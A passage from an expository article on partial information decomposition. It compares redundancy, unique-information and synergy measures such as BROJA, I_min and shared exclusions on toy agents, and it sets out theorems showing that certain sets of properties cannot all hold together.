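Among the nonnegative measures that satisfy the assumption, BROJA gives the most unique information and the least redundancy and synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues defend this extreme choice because synergy should concern how the inputs act together, and neither table records the inputs together. With any other measure that satisfies the assumption, the two tables alone would sometimes be enough to prove that synergy exists.

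BROJA also matches the bets on when unique information is zero. U₁ is zero exactly when Bob can use his own reading, and perhaps some coin tosses, to produce an artificial reading that has the same statistical relation to the action as X₁ does. By a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953, Bob can do this exactly when no bet favours Alice.

### The lock, the copying robot and the obstacle robot

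The lock shows how the minimisation works. The two tables together determine everything except how often the card and code are both valid but the lock stays closed. This never happens in the real lock, but it happens a quarter of the time in the alternative with the smallest conditional mutual information.

| Card | Code | Lock | Real probability | Probability in the minimising alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
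| Invalid | Invalid | Closed | ¼ | ½ |
| Invalid | Valid | Closed | ¼ | 0 |
| Valid | Invalid | Closed | ¼ | 0 |
| Valid | Valid | Closed | 0 | ¼ |
| Valid | Valid | Open | ¼ | ¼ |

In both columns, the card is valid but the lock stays closed a quarter of the time, and the same is true of the code. But in the alternative, the card and the code always agree, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the lock. The minimum is therefore zero, and neither input has unique information. This leaves 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, the same values that I_min gives.

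Each of the copying robot's actions fixes both sensor readings. If the robot went left slowly, the steering sensor must have read "left" and the speed sensor "slow". The real distribution is therefore the only one with the required tables, so there is nothing to search over. The unique information is the conditional mutual information, 1 bit for each sensor, and the redundancy and synergy are both zero. (A table in the paper prints a synergy of 1 bit for this case, but the paper's proof gives 0.) The same reasoning shows that BROJA has the identity property in general.

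It also applies to the robot with two obstacle sensors, whose action reveals which sensor fired, if either did. Again there is only one distribution to consider, so each sensor's unique information is the 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the action that remain when only the other sensor is known. The redundancy is 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits, and the synergy is zero. The redundancy equals the mutual information between the two sensors, which carry information about each other because they never fire together.

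| Agent | I_min: redundancy, unique, unique, synergy | BROJA: redundancy, unique, unique, synergy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying robot | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| XOR vehicle | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Obstacle robot | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.252, 0.667, 0.667, 0 |
| Lock | 0.311, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0, 0.5 |

BROJA separates the copying robot from the XOR vehicle. The obstacle robot is harder to judge because the measures disagree. I_min finds synergy when both sensors are silent and the robot goes straight, whereas BROJA treats the two silences as separate contributions that add up. A researcher asking whether the robot "integrates" its sensors would therefore answer yes using I_min and no using BROJA, from the same probability table.

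For any agent whose action reveals both inputs, BROJA has only one candidate distribution, the real one, so the synergy is zero. A very detailed description of behaviour can therefore remove synergy. For example, if the XOR agent also displayed its two inputs, its synergy would fall from 1 bit to zero, and each input would provide 1 bit of unique information.

For larger systems, BROJA usually requires a numerical search. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima, but Bertschinger and colleagues found that a standard Mathematica routine did not always reach the optimum, even for three independent bits. More seriously, BROJA provides a full decomposition only for two sources.

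### Ince's objection

In the alternative distribution for the lock, the card and the code always agree, although they are actually independent. Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, objects to the argument used to justify this. In that argument, Alice and Bob bet separately, so the test ignores how their readings vary together across trials. Ince compares them to two gamblers who play in private rooms of a casino and compare winnings afterwards. He thinks unique information should also show up when they play each other at the same table.

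His counter-example can be described as a robot that brakes for obstacles. Half the time there is no obstacle, neither sensor fires, and the robot drives on. The other half of the time exactly one of its two sensors fires, each equally often, and the robot brakes. Both sensors have the same joint distribution with the action, so an observer who sees only one sensor has no advantage, in any bet on the action, over an observer who sees only the other. BROJA and I_min both give 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.69 bits of synergy.

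Suppose Alice and Bob each guess whether the robot brakes and score 1 point for a correct guess. Alice doubles the stakes for both players whenever her sensor fires, and Bob does not know the stakes when he guesses. When neither sensor fires, both guess correctly that the robot drives on. When Alice's sensor fires, she guesses correctly for 2 points, while Bob, whose sensor has not fired, guesses wrong. When Bob's sensor fires, he is right and Alice is wrong, but only 1 point is at stake. Alice averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1 point per round, and Bob averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 0.75. If Bob sets the stakes instead, he has the advantage. Neither would have an advantage if the sensors always fired together.

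Ince concludes that each sensor has unique information because each sometimes fires when the other is silent. His measure gives each sensor 0.31 bits of unique information, with no redundancy and 0.38 bits of synergy.

The example shows that BROJA leaves out something real, but it does not quite refute the original test. In Ince's game the stakes depend on Alice's reading, so the payoff no longer depends only on the guess and the robot's action. A defender of BROJA can say that Alice benefits from knowing when Bob is likely to be wrong, which is different from knowing more about the action. Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. An engineer who can keep only one sensor will predict braking equally well with either, as BROJA implies. Someone who wants to know which sensor revealed a particular stop will find that only one of them did each time, as Ince's measure implies.

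Ince also thinks the identity property is too strong when the inputs are correlated. If two sensors match 80% of the time, the 20% of cases where they differ contribute negatively to their mutual information, because each reading makes the other less likely. Ince does not count those cases as overlap, so the redundancy for a copy of these sensors is 0.542 bits instead of 0.278. He therefore proposes a weaker version, the independent identity property, which requires only that independent inputs share no information about a copy of themselves. His measure gives the copying robot the same four values as BROJA.

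### If the four actions are only labels

Liardi and colleagues set out a case for I_min's answer by renaming the actions of the two-bit copy. Suppose the robot has four buttons instead of a steering wheel and a throttle. It presses A for left and slow, B for left and fast, C for right and slow, and D for right and fast. One sensor narrows the four buttons to either A and B or C and D, and the other narrows them to either A and C or B and D. The probabilities have not changed, and nothing in them assigns a separate part of the action to each sensor. The intuition that the sensors cannot overlap came from the robot's wiring, which the probability table does not include.

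As with the duplicate-input agent, different wiring can produce the same table. A second robot could take its direction from the first sensor but drive fast only when the two sensors disagree. Each pair of readings still leads to its own action, and the four actions are still equally likely, so the two robots differ only in what the actions are called. A designer would nevertheless expect synergy in the second robot, because its speed depends on an XOR. Finn and Lizier argue that a decomposition based only on probabilities has to treat such systems alike, which makes intuitions about mechanisms a poor guide to the right values.

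Their own measure also gives the two-bit copy 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. They reason about one action at a time. If the robot pressed A, each sensor rules out two of the other three buttons, with a combined probability of ½. Both sensors therefore give the same information about whether the robot pressed A, even though they rule out different buttons.

This argument removes one reason for the identity property, but it does not establish that I_min is right. BROJA uses the same unlabelled table, and the bets have the same outcomes after the renaming. If someone pays for a correct answer to whether the robot pressed one of A and B, the observer of the first sensor always wins and the observer of the second wins half the time. A measure that gives the first sensor no unique information cannot be measuring what that sensor is useful for. The bets do not prove that the redundancy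 is zero, because they show only that each sensor has some unique information.

That leaves room for a compromise, which Bertschinger and colleagues suggested in 2012, before they published BROJA. Whichever button the robot presses, both observers can rule out the same one of the four. If it presses A, for example, both know that it did not press D. They share this knowledge even though their sensors are independent, but neither knows that the other has it. On this view, the redundancy should be above zero and well below 1 bit. Bertschinger and colleagues suggested log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, the information gained by narrowing four possibilities to three. Each sensor would then provide 0.585 bits of unique information, and the synergy would be 0.415 bits.

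Most later measures agree with Harder and colleagues on independent inputs. Of the 19 that Liardi and colleagues compare, 13 assign no redundancy to the copying robot, and eight of those satisfy the full identity property. All 19 give the same result when the actions are renamed. Daniel Chicharro has proposed giving up that invariance, so that a decomposition could depend on whether an action is made of parts. With two inputs, no property has to be given up, because BROJA combines the identity property with invariance under renaming and nonnegative atoms. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* proves that no measure can combine all three properties for three or more inputs.

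## Two advisers who speak in turn: decomposing a single decision

An agent has two advisers. On each occasion, one stays silent and the other says "1" or "2", and the agent takes the action with that number. It therefore always learns what to do from exactly one of its inputs. The four cases are equally likely. Finn and Lizier devised this distribution, in abstract form, to show what goes wrong when a measure is based only on averages.

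Each action has probability ½, so the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. An adviser who speaks removes all of it, and an adviser who is silent removes none. Each adviser therefore carries 0.5 bits on average, and the two together carry 1 bit. The equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.5 bits.

I_min puts the redundancy at the top of that range. When the agent takes action 1, adviser 1 has said "1" half the time, which reduces the surprise of the action from 1 bit to 0, and has been silent the other half, which leaves it at 1 bit. Adviser 1 therefore gives 0.5 bits of specific information about action 1. The value is the same for adviser 2 and for action 2, so the decomposition has 0.5 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

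BROJA gives the same four numbers. It uses an alternative distribution in which the advisers either say the same word or are both silent. Each adviser's individual relation to the action is unchanged, but the second adviser now adds nothing to the first, so the unique information is zero.

This is an odd account of how the agent behaves, because the advisers never give the same advice at the same time and the agent never combines two pieces of advice. Finn and Lizier trace the result to the assumption that unique information depends only on how each input, taken separately, relates to the action. The two advisers relate to the action identically, so no measure based on this assumption can give either of them any unique information.

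### Averages, actions and events

A decomposition can describe behaviour at three levels. The coarsest is an average over everything the agent does. Specific information covers one action, averaged over all the readings that can accompany it. The finest level is a single event, which consists of one pair of readings and the action that followed.

For the robot with two obstacle sensors, the second level was detailed enough, because each action occurs with only one pair of readings. But with the advisers, action 1 can occur in two ways, and specific information averages over both. For this reason, Finn and Lizier describe I_min as only "semi-pointwise".

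At the level of the event, the basic quantity is pointwise mutual information:

i(x; a) = log₂ [p(a | x) / p(a)]

Pointwise mutual information compares the probability of the action for someone who has seen the reading x with its probability for someone who has not. Its average over all events is ordinary mutual information. Some early information theorists, including Robert Fano, derived the pointwise quantities first and then Shannon's averages from them.

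| Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Action | Adviser 1 alone | Adviser 2 alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | "1" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "1" | Silent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent | "2" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "2" | Silent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Nothing in this table depends on a choice of redundancy measure. Finn and Lizier argue that the choice is obvious here, because in every row one adviser provides no information, so the two have none to share. With zero redundancy in each row, the three equations give 1 bit of unique information for the adviser who spoke and no synergy. On average, each adviser has 0.5 bits of unique information.

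### Readings that mislead

Pointwise mutual information can be negative, unlike ordinary mutual information. For example, a valid card provides −0.585 bits when the lock stays closed. Finn and Lizier call this misinformation, without implying any intent to deceive. The card is informative on average, but in this case it made the actual outcome look less likely.

The card's mutual information with the lock measures how fast a gambler who sees the card can grow her money. Suppose she stakes all of it on the lock at fair odds, which return 4 times a stake on "opens" and 4/3 times a stake on "stays closed". By a theorem of John Kelly's, her best long-run strategy is to divide the money according to the probabilities given the card. If the card is valid, she puts half on each outcome, so she doubles her money if the lock opens and keeps two thirds of it if the lock stays closed. The base-2 logarithms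 of these factors, 1 and −0.585, are the pointwise information. If the card is invalid, she puts everything on "stays closed" and multiplies her money by 4/3, which gives 0.415 bits. The average over all cases is 0.311 bits, the card's mutual information with the lock.

The simplest pointwise measure of redundancy takes the smaller of the two inputs' values in each event. This works for the advisers, where the smaller value is always 0, but negative values rule it out. When the card is valid and the code is not, the card has −0.585 bits and the code has +0.415. The measure would give a redundancy of −0.585 bits, counting the card's misinformation as shared with the code, although the code pointed to the right outcome.

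### Specificity and ambiguity

Finn and Lizier avoid the problem by writing pointwise information as a difference between two quantities that are never negative:

i(x; a) = log₂ (1/p(x)) − log₂ (1/p(x | a))

The first term is the specificity of the reading, and the second is its ambiguity. A reading rules out every case in which the input had a different value. Ruling out cases that belong to other actions helps an observer, while ruling out cases that belong to the action that occurred hinders them. Specificity depends on the total probability ruled out, and ambiguity depends on the part of it that belonged to the action that occurred.

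The redundancy in an event is then the smaller specificity minus the smaller ambiguity:

r = minᵢ log₂ (1/p(xᵢ)) − minᵢ log₂ (1/p(xᵢ | a))

The two minima can come from different inputs. Taking a minimum counts equal-sized exclusions as the same information even if they rule out different alternatives, as in Finn and Lizier's argument about the two-bit copy.

Suppose adviser 1 is silent and adviser 2 says "1". Adviser 1's silence has probability ½, so its specificity is 1 bit. Adviser 2's "1" has probability ¼, so its specificity is 2 bits. Given action 1, the silence and the word each have probability ½, so each has an ambiguity of 1 bit. The redundancy is 1 − 1 = 0, so adviser 2's 1 bit of information about the action is all unique, and there is no synergy. The other three events work the same way, so each adviser provides an average of 0.5 bits of unique information, as in the informal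 argument.

The calculation also shows why silence is uninformative. Silence rules out half of all cases, and those cases are split equally between the two actions.

The result is less satisfying for the obstacle robot. Each of its actions fixes both sensor readings, so the ambiguity is always zero and the measure only compares specificities. All four atoms are the same as for I_min, and the silence of the two sensors still counts as shared information when the robot goes straight.

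### What an "or" statement reveals

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, compare the content of the exclusions instead of their size. Suppose the inputs read x₁ and x₂. Someone who sees only the first input can be sure that the statement "the first input is x₁ or the second is x₂" is true, and so can someone who sees only the second. The statement rules out exactly the cases that both readings rule out. The shared-exclusions measure takes the redundancy in an event to be the pointwise information that this statement provides about the action:

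r = log₂ [p(a | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(a)]

The same idea applies to every position in the redundancy lattice. For the mixed position {1}{23}, the statement is "input 1 is x₁, or input 2 is x₂ and input 3 is x₃".

When adviser 1 is silent and adviser 2 says "1", the statement is "adviser 1 is silent or adviser 2 says '1'". It is true whenever adviser 1 is silent, and the two actions are then equally likely. The redundancy is therefore 0, as in the other events, and each adviser again has 0.5 bits of unique information on average.

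When the obstacle robot goes straight, the statement is "the left sensor is silent or the right sensor is silent". This is always true because the sensors never fire together, so it carries no information. When the robot turns right, the statement is "the left sensor fires or the right sensor is silent". This rules out only a left turn, which raises the probability of a right turn from ⅓ to ½, so the measure gives 0.585 bits of redundancy.

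| Action | Redundancy | Unique to left sensor | Unique to right sensor | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Turn right | 0.585 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left | 0.585 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.390 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.138 |

The rows for the two turns match those for I_min, but the first row does not. The two silences now count as separate contributions, which addresses the objection that I_min treats equal amounts of information as the same information. The remaining 0.415 bits of synergy arise because the second exclusion provides more information once the first has taken place. Ruling out one of three actions raises the probability of going straight from ⅓ to ½, a gain of 0.585 bits. Ruling out one of the remaining two raises it from ½ to 1, a gain of 1 bit.

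Shared exclusions also gives the two-bit copy a redundancy of 0.415 bits, the compromise that Bertschinger and colleagues had suggested in 2012. Its formula contains no minimum, so the redundancy varies smoothly with the probabilities. Makkeh and colleagues wanted this property so that artificial neurons could learn by adjusting their redundancy or synergy directly.

### Negative atoms

Both pointwise measures explain the advisers well and do strange things to simpler agents.

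For the XOR agent, suppose both inputs are 1, so the action is 0. The statement "the first input is 1 or the second is 1" leaves three equally likely cases, and the action is 0 in only one of them. The statement therefore lowers the probability of that action from ½ to ⅓, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. By symmetry, every event has the same redundancy, so this is also the average. The equations then give each input 0.585 bits of unique information and leave only 0.415 bits of synergy, although XOR had been the standard example of an agent whose one bit is all synergy.

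*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* interprets these numbers through two observers who each see one input. They share the "or" statement, and anyone who relied on that alone would bet on the wrong action. Each observer's full reading brings the probability of the right action back to ½. The unique information of +0.585 bits is this correction, and it exactly cancels the misleading shared information because neither input is informative alone.

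A negative *average* is harder to explain, since someone who was regularly misled would learn to bet the other way. Makkeh and colleagues explain it by imagining a receiver who hears true "or" statements about the inputs but does not know whether one or both halves of a statement are true. For each pair of XOR inputs there are three such statements. A receiver who always picks the likelier action is right for the two statements with one true half and wrong for the one with two true halves. Over all four input pairs, the receiver guesses correctly eight times and wrongly four times, so trusting the statements is sensible. The redundancy averages over only the four statements that led to mistakes, so it comes out negative. This interpretation is coherent, but the receiver is rather contrived, and nobody studying an agent is in that position.

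Negative redundancy also breaks the monotonicity axiom. If the XOR agent gets a third, broken sensor that always gives the same reading, the "or" statement for all three inputs is always true and so carries no information. Adding the useless sensor therefore raises the redundancy from −0.585 bits to 0. Makkeh and colleagues accept this, because a larger group of inputs can share more net information than a smaller one if the information it no longer shares was misleading. They also show that the informative and misinformative parts of the measure each satisfy the axiom and have no negative atoms.

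Finn and Lizier's measure gives XOR the conventional 1 bit of synergy and nothing else, but it gives odd results when the agent ignores an input. Suppose the two inputs are independent fair coins and the agent copies the first. Every reading of either input has a specificity of 1 bit. The first input has no ambiguity, since the action reveals it, and the second has 1 bit. The redundancy is the smaller specificity minus the smaller ambiguity, or 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The second input carries no information in total, so its unique information must be −1 bit, and the synergy is then 1 bit. The inputs thus appear to share one bit about the action and to provide another in combination, although the agent ignores the second input.

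Their explanation is easier to follow with an input that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent obeys a reliable adviser, and a second adviser gives the same advice three times in four and the opposite advice otherwise. Finn and Lizier's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, 0.811 bits of synergy, no unique information for the reliable adviser and −0.811 bits for the second. The second adviser therefore carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about the agent's action in total. Finn and Lizier say that only its errors distinguish it from the first adviser, so what is unique to it is misinformation. Shared exclusions also gives the second adviser negative unique information, −0.367 bits, but gives the reliable adviser 0.443 bits, with 0.557 bits of redundancy and 0.367 bits of synergy.

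This reading faces a serious objection. Whenever the first input determines the action, the second adds no information about the action, so the second input's unique information and the synergy must sum to zero. A measure without negative atoms must set both to zero. A measure that gives the second input −0.811 bits of unique information must also give 0.811 bits of synergy, even though the agent obeys only one adviser. A researcher who took synergy as a sign of integration would wrongly conclude that this agent combines its inputs.

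The ignored coin also undermines the argument that the advisers share nothing. Finn and Lizier assumed this because in every event one of the advisers provides zero pointwise information. The coin provides zero pointwise information in every event too, yet their measure counts a whole bit as shared. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* calls the principle "no information, no redundancy" and notes that both pointwise measures violate it. That paper, by the three inventors of shared exclusions and Philip Matthias, finds a principled motivation for the violation in the shared-knowledge reading, but says that measures of this kind bear the burden of proof. One compensating advantage is that they satisfy the target chain rule, which I_min and BROJA do not.

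The table compares the two measures on the agents so far. Each cell lists redundancy, the two unique informations and synergy, in bits.

| Agent | Specificity and ambiguity | Shared exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two advisers | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Obstacle robot | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.390, 0.528, 0.528, 0.138 |
| Copying robot | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
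| Lock | 0.561, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | 0.123, 0.189, 0.189, 0.311 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Second input ignored | 1, 0, −1, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, −0.415, 0.415 |

The two measures agree on only one agent, the advisers. Both measures have the same starting point, but different pointwise decompositions can give different answers.

An estimate from continuous data may not match the value that the same rule gives for clean, discrete inputs. In *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, Yang, Wang and Hu (2025) built a tool that applies the rule of two minima to individual examples of data such as video with sound, using trained models to estimate how surprising each reading is. They tested it on simple logic rules with added noise. For OR, which has the same decomposition as the lock, the tool reported about 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique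 information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Those are the I_min and BROJA values, and Yang and colleagues also list them as the correct answer. For noiseless OR, however, the rule of two minima gives 0.561 bits of redundancy, −0.25 bits of unique information for each input and 0.75 bits of synergy.

### Do the inputs produce the action or describe it?

James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement*, explain the disagreement about the advisers differently. They borrow a measure from cryptography, the number of secret bits per occasion that one adviser and the agent can agree on while the other adviser eavesdrops. This number depends on who may make public announcements.

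If adviser 1 may make announcements, it can say on which occasions it spoke without repeating what it said. On those occasions adviser 1 and the agent both know the word, and adviser 2, who was silent, does not. They therefore share one secret bit on half the occasions, which gives 0.5 bits of unique information. If only the agent may make announcements, and it has only the record of its actions, it cannot tell which occasions were adviser 1's. Anything it announces helps both advisers equally, so no secret is possible. Unique information is then zero, and redundancy and synergy are 0.5 bits each, the same values that I_min and BROJA give.

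James and colleagues connect the first version with sources that jointly produce the target, like a committee designing a camel, and the second with sources that are partial views of the target, like the blind men describing an elephant. An agent's inputs produce its action, so the first picture seems to fit better here, which supports the pointwise answer.

But the first version does not work as a general definition. In another of their examples, the inputs carry 0.311 and 0.5 bits about the target, and the test gives them 0 and 0.5 bits of unique information. Subtracting each input's unique information from its total gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits for one and 0 for the other, but the two should be equal. Of the four versions that James and colleagues tried, only the one in which whoever observes the target makes all the announcements avoids such contradictions.

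A researcher who dislikes negative atoms can also get the pointwise answer for the advisers by splitting the data according to who speaks. When adviser 1 speaks, adviser 2 is always silent and carries no information, so even I_min and BROJA give adviser 1 the whole bit as unique information. The same holds for adviser 2 on the other occasions, so each adviser averages 0.5 bits of unique information. However, the researcher has to know beforehand which distinction matters. Splitting the data can also give a different answer from decomposing it whole, and the two then have to be reconciled. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* examines a similar case, in which a third source reveals which of two inputs currently copies the target. For an observer who already has the third source, I_min gives the two inputs 0.5 bits of redundancy when it is read off the full set of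 atoms, but none when the data are split first.

### Explaining one decision

Suppose someone asks why the agent took action 1 on an occasion when adviser 2 spoke. The averages from I_min and BROJA show that the two advisers are equally informative about the action, and that both together are twice as informative as either alone. This would help an engineer deciding whether to remove one, but it does not answer the question. Specific information shows how much each adviser reveals about action 1 on average, but that average still includes occasions when adviser 1 spoke.

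The pointwise values of 0, 1 and 1 bit are enough to answer it. Adviser 1's silence left the action as uncertain as before, and adviser 2's word settled it. These values can be calculated from the probability table without choosing a measure, so they are the safest thing to report about a single decision. The sign of a pointwise value also shows whether an input made the outcome more or less likely. If the lock stays closed despite a valid card, for example, the values are −0.585 bits for the card and +0.415 bits for the code.

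The atoms of a single event depend more on the choice of measure. When the obstacle robot goes straight, each sensor provides 0.585 bits and the two together provide 1.585 bits, whichever measure is used. But the sensors share 0.585 bits of this under some measures and nothing under others, so a claim about what they share has to include the definition used.

Even the undisputed numbers measure how much a reading changes a prediction, not how much it controls the action. If the advisers said "1" nine times in ten, the agent would obey them exactly as before. But an observer would already expect action 1, so hearing "1" would provide only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits.

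## Three inputs with a parity check: properties no measure can combine

An agent reads three binary inputs. The first two are independent fair bits, and the third is their parity, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The agent reports all three bits as its action, so the action is 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with probability 1/4.

There are 2 bits of information to divide up. Each input alone provides 1 bit, and any two provide both bits because they determine the third. Yet any two inputs are independent of each other. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) used this distribution in *Reconsidering unique information* to prove that no measure can satisfy the Williams and Beer axioms and the identity property without producing negative atoms.

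### Three bits that do not fit into two

The proof works up the redundancy lattice from the bottom. If the action encoded only inputs 1 and 2, the identity property would set their redundancy to their mutual information, which is zero. The real action also encodes the parity, but inputs 1 and 2 determine the parity, so 000, 011, 101 and 110 only relabel 00, 01, 10 and 11. Inputs 1 and 2 therefore have zero redundancy about the real action too. The same argument applies to the other two pairs. Since adding a source cannot increase redundancy, the redundancy of all three inputs is also zero, and so is every atom on the two lowest levels.

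One level up is {1}{23}, the information an observer can get either from input 1 or from inputs 2 and 3 together. Inputs 2 and 3 determine input 1, so the two groups have 1 bit of mutual information, and by the identity property they share 1 bit about the action. The atoms below are all zero, so the whole bit belongs to {1}{23}. By symmetry, {2}{13} and {3}{12} also have 1 bit each.

The next position is {12}{13}{23}, the information available from any pair. Every pair determines the whole action, so the cumulative value is 2 bits. The three 1-bit atoms lie below this position, so subtracting them leaves an atom of 2 − 3 = −1 bit here.

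The table compares this result with two measures that lack the identity property. All other atoms are zero.

| Where an observer can get the information | With the identity property | I_min | Shared exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either of two inputs (three atoms) | 0 each | 0 each | 0.415 each |
| One input, or the other two together (three atoms) | 1 each | 0 each | 0.170 each |
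| Any pair, but no single input | −1 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first column counts three 1-bit facts, one for each reading, because an observer can learn each reading directly or work it out from the other two. This is a sensible description of the agent, but any two of the facts imply the third, so counting all three gives one bit too many. The −1 corrects for this.

I_min and shared exclusions produce no negative atom here because they count independent inputs as sharing information. I_min counts 1 bit as available from every input, because each input provides 1 bit of specific information about each action. Shared exclusions still produces negative atoms for other agents, such as the XOR agent.

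### What the contradiction needs

Philip Matthias, Abdullah Makkeh, Michael Wibral and Aaron Gutknecht strengthened the theorem in December 2025, in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*. Their proof counts bits instead of working up through the lattice. Each of the three inputs carries 1 bit about the action, which adds up to 3 bits, but together they carry only 2. If no atom is negative, at least two of the inputs must therefore share some information, which the identity property rules out.

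This version needs the identity property only for pairs of independent inputs, whereas Rauh and colleagues also applied it to groups such as {23}. It does not assume that adding a source can never increase redundancy, and it still works if the agent has any number of further inputs. It also makes explicit the assumption that renaming the actions does not change the atoms, which the 2014 proof used without stating. This assumption is needed to connect the action 011 with the action 01.

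The theorem does not apply to agents with two inputs, as BROJA shows. For three or more inputs, someone could still dismiss it by rejecting the identity property, which is controversial, but the same paper's main result does not depend on that property.

### Direction first or speed first

Matthias and colleagues considered three properties that extend familiar features of mutual information:

- Non-negativity: no atom is ever below zero.
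- The target chain rule: redundancy about a two-part action equals redundancy about the first part plus redundancy about the second part given the first.
- Re-encoding invariance: giving the readings or the actions new names, one for each old name, leaves every atom unchanged.

In symbols, the chain rule, which Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2012, is

I∩(X₁, X₂; (A₁, A₂)) = I∩(X₁, X₂; A₁) + I∩(X₁, X₂; A₂ | A₁)

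The last term is the redundancy calculated separately for each value of A₁ and then averaged. Mutual information has all three properties, but no decomposition can have them all, even for two inputs.

The proof uses the robot that takes its direction from the first of two independent sensors and drives fast only when the sensors disagree. Its action has two parts, direction and speed, and we can apply the chain rule to them in either order.

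Suppose direction comes first. The second sensor carries no information about the direction, so the sensors cannot share any. Once the direction is known, the first sensor's reading is known too, so it adds no information about the speed, and the sensors again share none. The redundancy about the whole action is therefore 0 + 0 = 0 bits.

Now suppose speed comes first. Neither sensor alone carries any information about the speed, so they share none. But the speed shows whether the sensors agree, so an observer who knows the speed can work out the direction from either sensor. Given the speed, the sensors therefore share the whole bit about the direction. The redundancy about the action is now 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

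"Left and fast" is the same action as "fast and left", so re-encoding invariance requires the two totals to be equal, but they differ.

The argument uses non-negativity to fix the four separate values. In three of the four cases, at least one sensor carries no information, so the redundancy is at most zero and, by non-negativity, exactly zero. In the fourth case, the direction given the speed, each sensor carries 1 bit and both together carry 1 bit. The redundancy must then be exactly 1 bit, because it is at least the co-information, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and at most the 1 bit that either sensor carries.

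Liardi and colleagues explain why mutual information doesn't have this problem. Redundancy depends on how the sources relate to each other, and learning part of the action can change that relation. For example, learning the speed makes two independent sensors interchangeable, while learning the direction makes the first sensor constant. Mutual information treats the inputs as a single source, so no such relation matters.

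### How little the proof assumes

The proof uses re-encoding invariance only to swap the two parts of the action. It also needs much less than non-negativity. Two requirements are enough:

- No information, no redundancy: an input that is independent of the action shares no information about it with any other input.
- Full information, full redundancy: if each of two inputs determines the action, they share all the information about it.

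Allowing negative atoms is therefore not enough to make the chain rule hold. Ince's measure has negative atoms, but it meets both requirements and is invariant under renaming, so it cannot satisfy the chain rule.

Shared exclusions satisfies the chain rule because it drops the first requirement. For the robot above, taking direction first gives 0.415 bits for the direction and 0 for the speed. Taking speed first gives −0.585 bits for the speed and 1 bit for the direction. Both orders total 0.415 bits, but only because the sensors share a positive amount of information about the direction, though the second sensor carries none, and a negative amount about the speed, though neither sensor alone carries any. Finn and Lizier's measure also satisfies the chain rule, with 1 + 0 bits in one order and 0 + 1 in the other.

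All the atoms are fixed combinations of redundancy values, so redundancy obeys a chain rule exactly when every atom does. Starting from synergy or unique information instead of redundancy therefore does not help.

Unlike the 2014 theorem, this one needs only two inputs and does not assume the identity property. In 2018, Finn and Lizier proved that the same three properties conflict if a measure also has the identity property, and they took this as evidence against the identity property. Matthias and colleagues prove that non-negativity and the chain rule already imply the identity property, so rejecting it cannot remove the conflict. The new theorem does not rule out a measure that has all three properties on a restricted class of agents, or only for continuous variables.

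### Nineteen measures and a theorem prover

Liardi and colleagues independently found a version of the chain-rule result and published it in their March 2026 review. They prove that the chain rule conflicts with the three Williams and Beer axioms, again using the robot's distribution. They assume that the order of the parts does not matter.

The review also checks 19 measures against some twenty proposed properties, with a proof or counterexample for each case that earlier papers had not settled. BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, and Ince's measure the fewest, five. Only two measures, shared exclusions and Finn and Lizier's, satisfy the target chain rule, and both violate the axiom that adding a source never increases redundancy.

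To find out which combinations remain possible, Liardi and colleagues encoded the properties and the known theorems in Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true. They then searched for the largest compatible sets. With the Williams and Beer axioms and two inputs, only the chain rule has to go. With more inputs, there are three options:

| What a measure gives up besides the chain rule | Properties left |
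| --- | --- |
| Non-negative atoms for three or more inputs | 18 |
| Re-encoding invariance and strong symmetry | 17 |
| Both forms of the identity property and strong symmetry | 16 |

Strong symmetry means that redundancy stays the same when a source and the target are swapped. None of the 19 measures has this property, so losing it makes little practical difference. A measure that doesn't satisfy the axiom about adding sources can still satisfy the chain rule and 16 other properties, but it must allow negative atoms.

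The prover can rule out a combination of properties, but it cannot guarantee that a measure with the remaining properties exists, because it relies only on theorems already proved. No existing measure reaches any of these limits. Liardi and colleagues see this as a reason to look for better measures, but also as a sign that more incompatibilities may exist.

### Negative atoms, whole actions or labelled parts

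A researcher who wants to explain an agent has to give something up, and the best choice depends on the explanation.

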